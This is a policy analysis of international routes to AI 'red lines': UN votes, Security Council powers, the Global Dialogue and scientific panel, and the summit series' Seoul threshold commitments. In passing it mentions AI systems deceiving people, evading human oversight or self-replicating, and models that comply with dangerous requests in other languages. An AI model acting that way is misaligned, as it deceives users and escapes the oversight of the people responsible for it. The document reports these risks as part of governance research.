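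The United States led the Assembly's first AI resolution, but the Trump administration has since rejected global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Earlier that month he had dismissed warnings that AI might destroy humanity as "a HOAX", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*.

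Trump repeated the position in November at the Asia-Pacific (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. VOA reported that he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" super intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he added that his government would not let that happen.

These statements are aimed at regulation by international bodies, so they leave a little more room for a narrow ban that governments enforce themselves. In the same speech, Trump said that the technology had "some bad elements" that required care. According to Bessent, Trump also agreed with Xi during his visit to Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in military decisions. This is unlikely to lead to much at the UN, because the United States voted against the nuclear-command resolution even though it created no regulator. But a draft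 that bans one specific act is harder to attack as a globalist scheme than one that sets up an inspectorate.

China has consistently supported a central role for the UN, and evidently sees no need to choose between that and bilateral talks with the United States. In 2024 its ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman said that China wanted the UN at the centre of a fairer system of AI governance, and in the same answer called the new dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

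This support has required few concessions from China so far. The texts it has backed most openly deal with access to technology and the UN's role in the discussion, and its officials have not offered to let outsiders inspect Chinese models. Fu has also urged countries to promote open-source models, which could conflict with a red line on releasing dangerous systems. China would probably vote for a resolution about the UN's role, but its support for a particular ban on systems is much less certain, and a sponsor should ask about it during the informal consultations.

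### The value of a vote without Washington

Sceptics argue that an Assembly vote without the United States is empty, because a recommendation Washington has rejected will not restrain American developers. Even Guterres seems to accept part of this argument. According to Business Standard, he said in September that the countries most capable in frontier AI should contact one another and agree on some common guardrails. A weak result can also help a proposal's opponents. Russia's draft won votes from 41% of UN members, and Britain immediately cited the division as evidence that the text lacked consensus.

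Supporters of a vote have two replies. The first is that it creates agreed language, wording that states have accepted once and can reuse. Resolutions can help to establish norms and give later negotiations a basis, according to Arab News' *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition*. There are now 118 governments on record for "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems. But the wording is agreed only among the states that accepted it. American diplomats can dismiss the 2025 resolution because their government voted against it. They would find it more awkward to disown the March 2024 text, which their government wrote. A mild sentence from 2024 is therefore more useful than a strong one from 2025 in a draft meant to win over Washington.

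There is little evidence so far for the second reply, that a large majority isolates the objectors and harms them politically. The United States was one of five opponents of the military AI text in 2025, and its public position did not soften over the next year. In the nuclear vote, Britain and France sided with it, and 44 other states abstained. If Bessent's account is right, the United States did later accept something similar to the military text's aims in Shenzhen, but there is no sign that the Assembly's votes influenced that decision.

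A vote is most worth holding when the resolution starts something that can continue without the United States, such as negotiations with a budget and a deadline. A declaration of principle is worth a vote mainly if support is overwhelming or the wording will be useful elsewhere. One that passes by 79 to 57 is of little use to later negotiators.

### The Security Council's powers and the veto

Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can impose legal duties and sanctions on all 193 UN member states. Chapter VII of the UN Charter gives it this power if it finds a threat to international peace, and states do not have to ratify its decisions. Nine of its fifteen members must vote in favour, and none of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) may vote against. An abstention does not count as a veto, so the Council could adopt a red line without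 American support as long as the United States did not vote against it.

The Security Council has made rules for the whole world before. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it passed resolution 1373, which obliged every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and, as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) recounts, created the Council's counter-terrorism machinery. Resolution 1540 (2004) is a closer model for AI. It requires states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and it leaves enforcement to national governments. A similar resolution on AI could oblige governments to stop their developers from releasing systems that give such groups serious help with biological weapons. Unlike a US–China treaty, it would also apply in countries where someone has stolen a model's weights.

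The Council adopted both resolutions unanimously because all five permanent members saw terrorism as a common threat. They are far from seeing AI that way. The United Kingdom chaired the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened a second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea followed in September 2025. The veto does not apply to procedural questions, so a permanent member can't use it to keep AI off the agenda. These meetings have drawn attention to AI but have not led to a binding decision on it.

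France convened the most prominent session on 23 September 2026. The speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, and the scientist Yoshua Bengio. Before the session, a European diplomat told Reuters that interacting algorithms might one day start a war, and that such dangers fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate" (The Straits Times, *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*).

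Most of their requests concerned information and testing. Altman wanted fast incident reporting and common standards for measuring what models can do, and Bengio asked for a shared definition of an AI incident, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Delangue called for more openness and warned against narratives based on fear. Amodei came closest to proposing a red line when he suggested "narrow" agreements that every member state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

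Governments can easily support Amodei's example, partly because it would require little of them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its member states to develop such weapons, with or without AI. A new ban would matter more if it placed duties on AI developers and came with the second item on his list, a way for states to assess models and verify commitments. That second item is also the part most likely to meet resistance.

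The permanent members divided much as they had elsewhere. Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that he wanted UN bodies to share best practices and help countries build their own capacity. Russia's delegate also argued for human control, but wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any dialogue to rest on consensus between governments, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). France urged countries to write common rules within the UN. Britain wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Fu called for closer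 cooperation and warned against a great power's "digital hegemony".

Given these positions, a resolution creating an international AI regulator would almost certainly fail. One modelled on Resolution 1540 would have a somewhat better chance, because it would work through national laws, as Russia prefers, and would not need a new global body. But neither Russia nor the United States has proposed such a text, and either could veto it. A serious incident might change their positions quickly, as happened in 2001, so a sponsor on the Council would benefit from having a draft ready.

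Even a successful resolution would raise questions of legitimacy. Fifteen governments would be making law for 193, and the permanent seats still reflect the balance of power in 1945, as the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* points out. Enforcement would also be uneven. The Council could punish a small state that ignored the red line, but the United States and China could each veto any measure against themselves.

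## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel

On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly also created two bodies that deal only with AI, through resolution 79/325. They are the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts assess research. No government called for a vote on the resolution. Governments probably found the bodies easy to accept because neither can make rules.

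### The terms of resolution 79/325

The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, held alternately in Geneva and New York. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) describes it as a platform for discussing international cooperation and sharing best practices, to help poorer countries benefit from AI. It has seven themes: safe and trustworthy systems, capacity-building, social and ethical effects, compatibility between national approaches, human rights, transparency and human oversight, and open-source models. No theme is about prohibitions, though a sponsor could raise a red line under safe systems or human oversight.

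Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each session of the Dialogue. Governments don't vote on or approve the summary. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum", and the organisers chose this format so that every country could take part on an equal footing.

Military AI is outside the scope of both bodies. The exclusion appears in the resolution's preamble, and negotiators tightened it during drafting. The second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) applied the words "non-military domain" only to the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital policy that called for the two bodies. The fourth draft, dated 17 July 2025, applied them to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue themselves. A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions or on autonomous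 weapons therefore has to be pursued in other forums.

The boundary is less clear for civilian models with military uses. Guterres told the Geneva meeting that AI "does not respect that line", because the same models and chips have moved onto the battlefield (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). A requirement that companies test whether their chatbots can help someone build a biological weapon would probably be in scope, since it concerns a commercial product. But a government that opposed it could argue that anything about weapons belongs in a disarmament body.

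### Forty experts who may not prescribe

The Secretary-General chose forty candidates for the panel through an open call and sent their names to the Assembly for appointment to three-year terms. He had to consider expertise, regional and gender balance, and government nominations. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't serve. The limit on nationality means Americans and Chinese can together hold at most four of the forty seats, although their countries build nearly all frontier models. This makes the panel more acceptable to other countries but limits how many members can have first-hand knowledge of the leading companies.

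More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed its forty members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and warned that authoritarian governments could influence such international bodies. The vote was much more favourable than those on AI in nuclear command or on Russia's draft, and America's main allies supported the panel.

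The resolution gives the panel some protection against outside influence. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, both as candidates and throughout their term. However, the rules don't bar company or government employees from serving. The panel also has no budget of its own and depends on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, which may come from companies as long as the UN makes them public. These arrangements give critics reason to question the panel's independence, but they don't show that anyone has influenced its findings.

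Supporters of red lines face a different problem with the panel's independence, because opponents could dismiss the panel's evidence as advocacy if it appeared to favour the campaign. One co-chair, Yoshua Bengio of Canada, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The other, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, announced the campaign at the General Assembly in September 2025.

The resolution requires the panel's annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is the formal reason the preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, made no recommendations. The panel can say how well safeguards work and what could happen if they fail, but governments decide what to prohibit. Making no recommendations was probably also prudent, since the Assembly has to decide in its next session whether to keep the panel.

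The co-chairs speak more freely outside the report. In UN News' *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*, Bengio said that evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems was growing. He said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm, either on their own or in the hands of malicious users, and that the world lacked the right national and international tools to govern AI. Ressa said that the consequences of waiting were getting worse. These statements help make the case for urgency, but they don't show where to draw a red line. To decide that, a drafter would need the panel to assess, for example, how reliably anyone can measure a model's ability to copy itself.

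The panel could do this in a thematic brief, which it may write on any subject it thinks necessary. One of its briefs, publicised at the Bridgetown summit in November, covered testing models in local languages. Panel member Vukosi Marivate said there that models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. This matters for red lines because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might comply in another language, so a test that a treaty relied on would have to cover both.

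### The first session in Geneva

Most of the world's governments sent representatives to the first Dialogue, held on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's account of the co-chairs' summary, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives a higher count of more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, and *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives similar figures. The co-chairs' figures are the safest to quote because they come from the official record.

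The Dialogue's strongest claim to legitimacy is the number of newcomers it included. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had not taken part in discussions of the subject before, according to UA.News.

The UN received 1,532 written submissions before the Dialogue. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments favoured capacity-building and most other groups favoured safety, but the design of the form makes this split hard to interpret. The OECD's reply (2026) shows that respondents could choose up to four of the seven official themes and then had 300 words to explain their choice. Prohibitions were not among the options, so someone who chose "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" might have wanted a ban on self-replicating systems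 or just better technical standards.

The speeches show more clearly where governments disagree. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law, according to an analysis on EJIL: Talk!. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement, and Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights in theirs. A delegation can leave a subject out without opposing it, but the omissions suggest that a ban on social scoring or mass surveillance could meet resistance if presented as a human rights measure. The same analysis found that universal access to AI was the only recurring theme likely to produce commitments.

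Guterres did call for some limits. He said AI could inform decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, but "humans must decide and answer". He also repeated his opposition to autonomous weapons and proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge for governments and companies. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said groups of countries from several regions could act first to protect children, without waiting for all 193 members to agree. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador and one of the two co-chairs, called the risks "very real" but said governments should not stop innovation.

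### Red lines and the co-chairs' summary

Three days before the session, Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organisation, asked the co-chairs to reflect red lines in the Dialogue's outcome and carry them into the work between sessions. According to eTrade for all, some panellists in Geneva also wanted human rights principles built into AI systems as "concrete obligations, safeguards and red lines".

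Afterwards, five civil society coalitions published a joint account of the meeting, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They asked the co-chairs to include bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that applies lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. To support the request, they cited the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which was a good choice because Washington wrote it. The proposed ban on lethal force went partly beyond the Dialogue's remit, which covers police robots but not weapons used by armies.

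The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of "emerging convergence" they named: AI has great promise if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks; unequal access to computing power, data and skills holds many countries back; human rights, and the protection of children in particular, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle"; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

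None of the four points is a prohibition. The sentence on children comes closest, but a duty to consider children's safety is very weak, because a company could fulfil it and still release a harmful product. The four points are also the co-chairs' own observations, so a sponsor couldn't cite them as language that states have accepted, even if one of them had clearly supported red lines.

The summary is still a useful guide to where governments might agree next. Joris de Mooij's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) singled out the protection of children among the recurring themes. A ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material is therefore probably the easiest prohibition to raise at the second session. Many countries already outlaw such material, so this ban would change less than one on dangerous frontier models,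 but it would set a precedent for including a prohibition in a text from this process.

### Guterres's request in Bridgetown

At the UN–Barbados summit on 23 November 2026, Guterres called for a risk management framework in two versions. In one, he set a one-year deadline and asked for independent and credible oversight, according to an AFP report carried in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. In the other, his closing call, he made the much weaker request that discussions begin, which a government could satisfy by attending a meeting.

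UA.News reports that the proposed framework would contain common safety measures, coordinated testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation of frontier models. Guterres did not want to impose one approach on every country. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that in his opening address he spoke of comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents. Most of this is groundwork for a red line, because states can't enforce a ban on a dangerous capability if each measures it differently. Governments would also accept common tests more easily than a prohibition.

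The summit produced no negotiated text, but it brought out the concerns of small countries. The UN's technology envoy told participants that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six, according to Mediafax. Asked about a hypothetical AI agent that hacks a Barbadian bank, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said the company behind the model should be liable. She also agreed that her government should be able to cut off access to a model in an emergency. Small states could write both rules into national law without a UN agreement, although enforcing them against a foreign company would be hard.

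French President Emmanuel Macron suggested in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can enter a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Such a requirement could make a red line effective without every government's consent, because companies would have to comply to sell in the participating countries. It would work better in a market as large as the EU than in one as small as Barbados, and it would not stop a developer from using a dangerous system internally.

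Nobody yet has a mandate to draft the framework. Guterres can appeal to governments but can't order them to negotiate. He has said he will advise his successor to pay particular attention to controlling AI. Unless a state proposes a resolution that assigns the work to a body, the request could easily lapse. Barbados would be an obvious sponsor because it has already hosted the summit.

### Ways in for an advocate

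The first Dialogue gave non-governmental groups several ways to take part. The second will probably offer mostly the same ones, but the UN hasn't yet published all the arrangements.

| Route | At the first Dialogue | Use for a red line |
|---|---|---|
| Written submission | 1,532 received; closed 30 April 2026 | Put exact wording on the public record |
| Co-chairing a thematic discussion | One state and one stakeholder for each of four discussions | Influence the questions that speakers address |
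| Side event | 59 events | Test a draft with delegates |
| Partnerships Hub | More than 350 initiatives; closed 23 June 2026 | Publicise a company's or government's own pledge |
| Scientific panel | Preliminary report published 1 July 2026 | Supply research on thresholds and tests |

A submission is the easiest route, though it has to compete with more than a thousand others. The seven themes will probably stay the same, so a group that wants a ban should choose the closest one and use the free text to state the prohibition, the definition it relies on and how someone could check compliance. In 2026 the portal closed about nine and a half weeks before the session. The next session is on 3–4 May 2027, so the same interval would put the deadline in late February.

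Co-chairing gives more influence but is much harder to obtain. Almost 200 people and organisations sent 366 expressions of interest in leading the thematic discussions, according to a letter from the co-chairs (United Nations, 2026). Applicants from outside government had to put forward a senior representative. A small campaign would do better to find out who has been chosen and offer them questions and evidence.

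Side events are useful mainly because of who comes to them. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes one held right after the first Dialogue, where two research and advocacy groups brought people from civil society, universities and companies together with the co-chairs at the UN's Geneva headquarters. At such a meeting, a drafter can find out which words a delegation could accept and whether it might sponsor a text. The UN also helped some participants from developing countries with travel costs, which matters for a campaign that needs sponsors outside the West.

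It makes sense to offer the panel evidence rather than proposals. Its mandate is to synthesise existing research, so it depends on others for the studies it assesses. Global Partners Digital asked it to prioritise evidence on high-risk AI. A more precise request would be a thematic brief on one threshold, such as how much help with a biological weapon current tests can detect. The panel may consult outside experts informally and can update the Assembly up to twice a year, so a brief could reach governments before the next annual report.

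### From common understandings to a mandate

A body that does not negotiate can still prepare the way for a prohibition. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, also avoids prescribing policy. It published its first assessment in 1990, and in December of that year the General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a climate treaty. Governments signed the treaty in 1992, though it set no binding limit on any country's emissions. The scientists had made the problem harder to deny, but the treaty came about because the Assembly gave a separate body a mandate to negotiate it.

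Governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard to disown later. Resolution 79/325 does not provide for such approval of the AI panel's findings. The AI experts can therefore write more frankly and quickly, but a government that dislikes their conclusions can say it never accepted them.

Under paragraph 8 of the resolution, the second Dialogue's co-chairs must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, a power the first Dialogue lacked. This comes close to negotiation, even though the UN says the Dialogue doesn't negotiate. The General Assembly's president appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as co-chairs on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

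These consultations are the best opening for a red line in the process. A common understanding would come from governments, so unlike a co-chairs' summary, it could serve as agreed language. Only governments will take part, so campaigners need a friendly delegation to propose their wording, though the co-chairs have to take other groups' contributions into account.

The resolution doesn't say how governments should reach agreement or what happens if they don't. If the co-chairs seek wording everyone can accept, a single determined government could probably keep a prohibition out. The mandate also covers priority areas, not rules. A realistic aim would be to get loss of human control over advanced systems named as a priority, with a request for further work on limits. This would be much less than a ban, but a sponsor could use it to justify the next step.

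That next step would come at the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. The common understandings are an official contribution to the review. A sponsor could propose a resolution there giving a committee a mandate to negotiate a red line. A campaign that already has a sponsor and a finished draft could skip the Dialogue and introduce its resolution earlier. The Dialogue is more useful to a campaign that still needs support from developing countries or hasn't settled its definitions.

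The same review may end the Dialogue or change its powers. The resolution calls for annual meetings, and the UN describes them as recurring, but the resolution arranges only the 2026 and 2027 sessions and leaves the Assembly to decide whether the two bodies continue. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after Geneva. Renewing the Dialogue under the same rules would bring more co-chairs' summaries, so those who want it to produce prohibitions would need a government to propose new terms that let it send draft texts to the Assembly. That government would have to start gathering votes before the May session.

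## The AI summit series

Governments have also met on AI outside the UN, at a series of summits that any willing state can offer to host. The first four took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Geneva will host the fifth in June 2027. The Bridgetown summit and the G7 meeting at Évian, both in 2026, were separate from this series.

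The summit series came closest to an international red line in Seoul, where 27 governments promised to work out when the risks of an AI system become severe, and leading companies promised to say when those risks become intolerable.

### How a summit works without a secretariat

No treaty set up the series, and it has no permanent staff, budget or list of members. A government volunteers to host the next summit, prepares it with the current host and pays most of the cost. Switzerland expects its main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

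The host of each summit chooses the theme and the guests, and its envoys send a draft declaration to other governments. Those governments ask for changes, and then each decides whether to endorse the text. No government has a veto, but a host that wants many signatures has a reason to weaken any sentence that would keep some governments from signing.

The final stage is very short. EU governments began their written vote on endorsing the Paris statement on 5 February 2025 and finished the next evening, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). On 7 February, three days before the summit, the Council circulated the text again with "a minor update in the title". At this stage, a government that disliked the text could still decline to endorse it but had little chance of changing it.

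Summit hosts have kept military AI out of the declarations, as the General Assembly kept it out of the Global Dialogue. According to a note on the Paris statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the statement covers only civil uses, as at previous summits.

| Summit | Main promise | Who endorsed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Cooperation on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | An international scientific report; the first national safety institutes |
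| Seoul, May 2024 | Governments: proposals on severe-risk thresholds. Companies: their own thresholds | 27 countries and the EU, without China; 16 companies, later 20 | No known joint proposal from governments; 12 company policies by December 2025 |
| Paris, February 2025 | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | An observatory for AI's energy use; a coalition for sustainable AI |
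| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access to AI, through voluntary initiatives | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Too early to judge |

### The Seoul promise on thresholds

The UK government (2023) described the Bletchley summit's declaration as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, but they didn't set limits on those models. A minister later told UK Parliament that Britain had also encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies.

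Six months later, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) went further by naming two groups of capabilities that could pose severe risks. The first was meaningful help for non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The second was the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example through deception or "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval. The Global Call's example of a ban on self-replicating systems includes almost the same condition about human approval.

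The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from these capabilities would be severe without adequate safeguards, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. They did not prohibit the capabilities. China attended the session but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The United States joined, as did France, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the four countries chosen to host the summits since then. Advocates can fairly ask each of them what became of the promise.

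Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, made a parallel promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and state when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. If safeguards could not keep the risks below that threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

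Beth Barnes, founder of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, welcomed these thresholds as "red lines". They are weaker than an agreed ban because each company sets its own thresholds and may still build a model with a dangerous capability if it considers its safeguards sufficient.

### What the companies delivered

Four more companies joined the commitments, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a policy. The other eight had missed the deadline by at least ten months. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of them with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories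 had kept the promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, did not sign.

Nine of the twelve published policies set capability thresholds and eight stated conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). So only eight of the twenty signatories had written down when they would stop building a model, although all twenty had promised not to build one whose risks they could not contain. All twelve policies also allow for revision, so a company can move a threshold as its models approach it.

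The companies' thresholds for biological weapons differed enough that a model could cross one and not another. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's covers models whose help to people with low to medium resources adds to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's policy at the time referred to significant help for people with a basic technical background. All three concern help for non-experts, which gives drafters a possible starting point for a common rule.

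Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear safety. The scores were low, which they thought natural in such a young field. They also found that the wording is often too vague to judge whether a company has kept its commitments, which is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to build on the policies.

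*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues for common thresholds on cyberattacks, biological risk and automated AI research. It argues that companies chose their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and that one company's precautions do less good if its competitors don't take similar ones. A threshold that governments agreed on could solve this problem if it covered every company able to build a model that reaches it.

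Part of the Seoul promise has since become law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it and explain how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. These rules make it harder for a company to have no policy, but still leave it much of the choice of where to set its thresholds.

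### Paris and New Delhi

Governments don't appear to have brought a joint proposal on thresholds to Paris, where the French hosts had chosen other priorities. Their statement called for open, inclusive and ethical AI and warned against market concentration, and the summit created an observatory for AI's energy use, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The newspaper counted 58 countries among the signatories, while the Law Gazette counted 60.

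The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, apparently for opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The United States gave no formal reason, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Firmer wording on dangerous capabilities might have persuaded Britain to sign, but would probably have made the United States even less willing.

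Safety advocates were disappointed too. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. A month after the summit, outside researchers took up part of the work that ministers had promised, publishing *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but no government had committed to acting on it.

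India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and focused mostly on spreading the technology's benefits. "Safe and trusted AI" was one of seven working themes. The United States endorsed the summit's declaration after refusing the one in Paris, and China endorsed both. The New Delhi text did not revive the Seoul thresholds, and it relied on voluntary initiatives, which probably made it easier for the United States to accept.

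The United States and China both endorsed the main declarations at two of the four summits, Bletchley and New Delhi, but neither declaration limited what an AI system may do. The United States supported the ministers' statement that came closest to setting such a limit, but China did not. Both countries have shown at the summits that they will sign a general text, but not yet that they will agree to a threshold.

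France returned to the subject in November 2026, outside the summit series. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, which the Élysée published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork. Its signatories agreed to create a public repository of non-sensitive test results. Government.nl's list of signatories includes no Chinese companies and omits Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI, which all signed in Seoul. Other governments and companies can still join. The announcement set out no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

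### The institute network and the scientific report

Two products of the early summits have lasted even as the summits' themes changed. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Britain launched the first national AI safety institute to test models and do research for the government. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link such institutes, according to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The signatories included the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not China.

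The resulting network began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names. The new name does not necessarily change the network's technical work, and the US government may find it easier to support a body devoted to measurement.

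The network can't prohibit anything or force a company to allow inspections of its models, but it can help governments measure a capability in the same way. For example, a sponsor could ask the network's members to develop a common test for self-replication while diplomats argue about what result should trigger a ban. China's absence from the founding group is a drawback because its government may not trust a test it didn't help design.

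The other lasting product is the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned and Yoshua Bengio leads. An interim edition came out in time for the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report gives governments a common account of the evidence, much as the UN's newer scientific panel is meant to do, but it focuses on general-purpose AI and its risks.

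The report also covers what happened to the Seoul promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes company frameworks as sets of "if-then commitments", in which the company responds in a stated way if a model reaches a stated capability. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies often leave their risk thresholds implicit in decisions such as delaying a release, rather than basing them on measurable evidence of harm. It also cited research showing that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. For most limits on systems, protecting weights matters more than marking content.

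### Speed and reach against drift

The first argument for summits is speed. In the six months between Bletchley and Seoul, governments and companies went from a general statement about risk to a list of dangerous capabilities. A UN committee might have taken much longer. Summits can also produce several texts at once, each with different signatories. In Seoul, a small group of leaders, a larger group of ministers and the companies each adopted their own text, so a reluctant government could not hold back the rest.

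The other advantage of the summits is that companies attend, and companies can change their practices without waiting for a treaty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces AI red lines back to the two threshold texts from Seoul, and from those texts forward to the companies' frameworks and the Global Call. On that account, the Seoul summit started work that continued after its hosts had turned to other matters.

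The objection is that nobody is responsible for following up at one summit on the promises made at the last. Nobody had the job of reminding ministers that their proposals were due in Paris, and the French hosts were free to hold a different kind of meeting. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (April 2026) reported that people consulted about the Swiss summit felt "clear frustration" with meetings that produce principles but don't carry them out.

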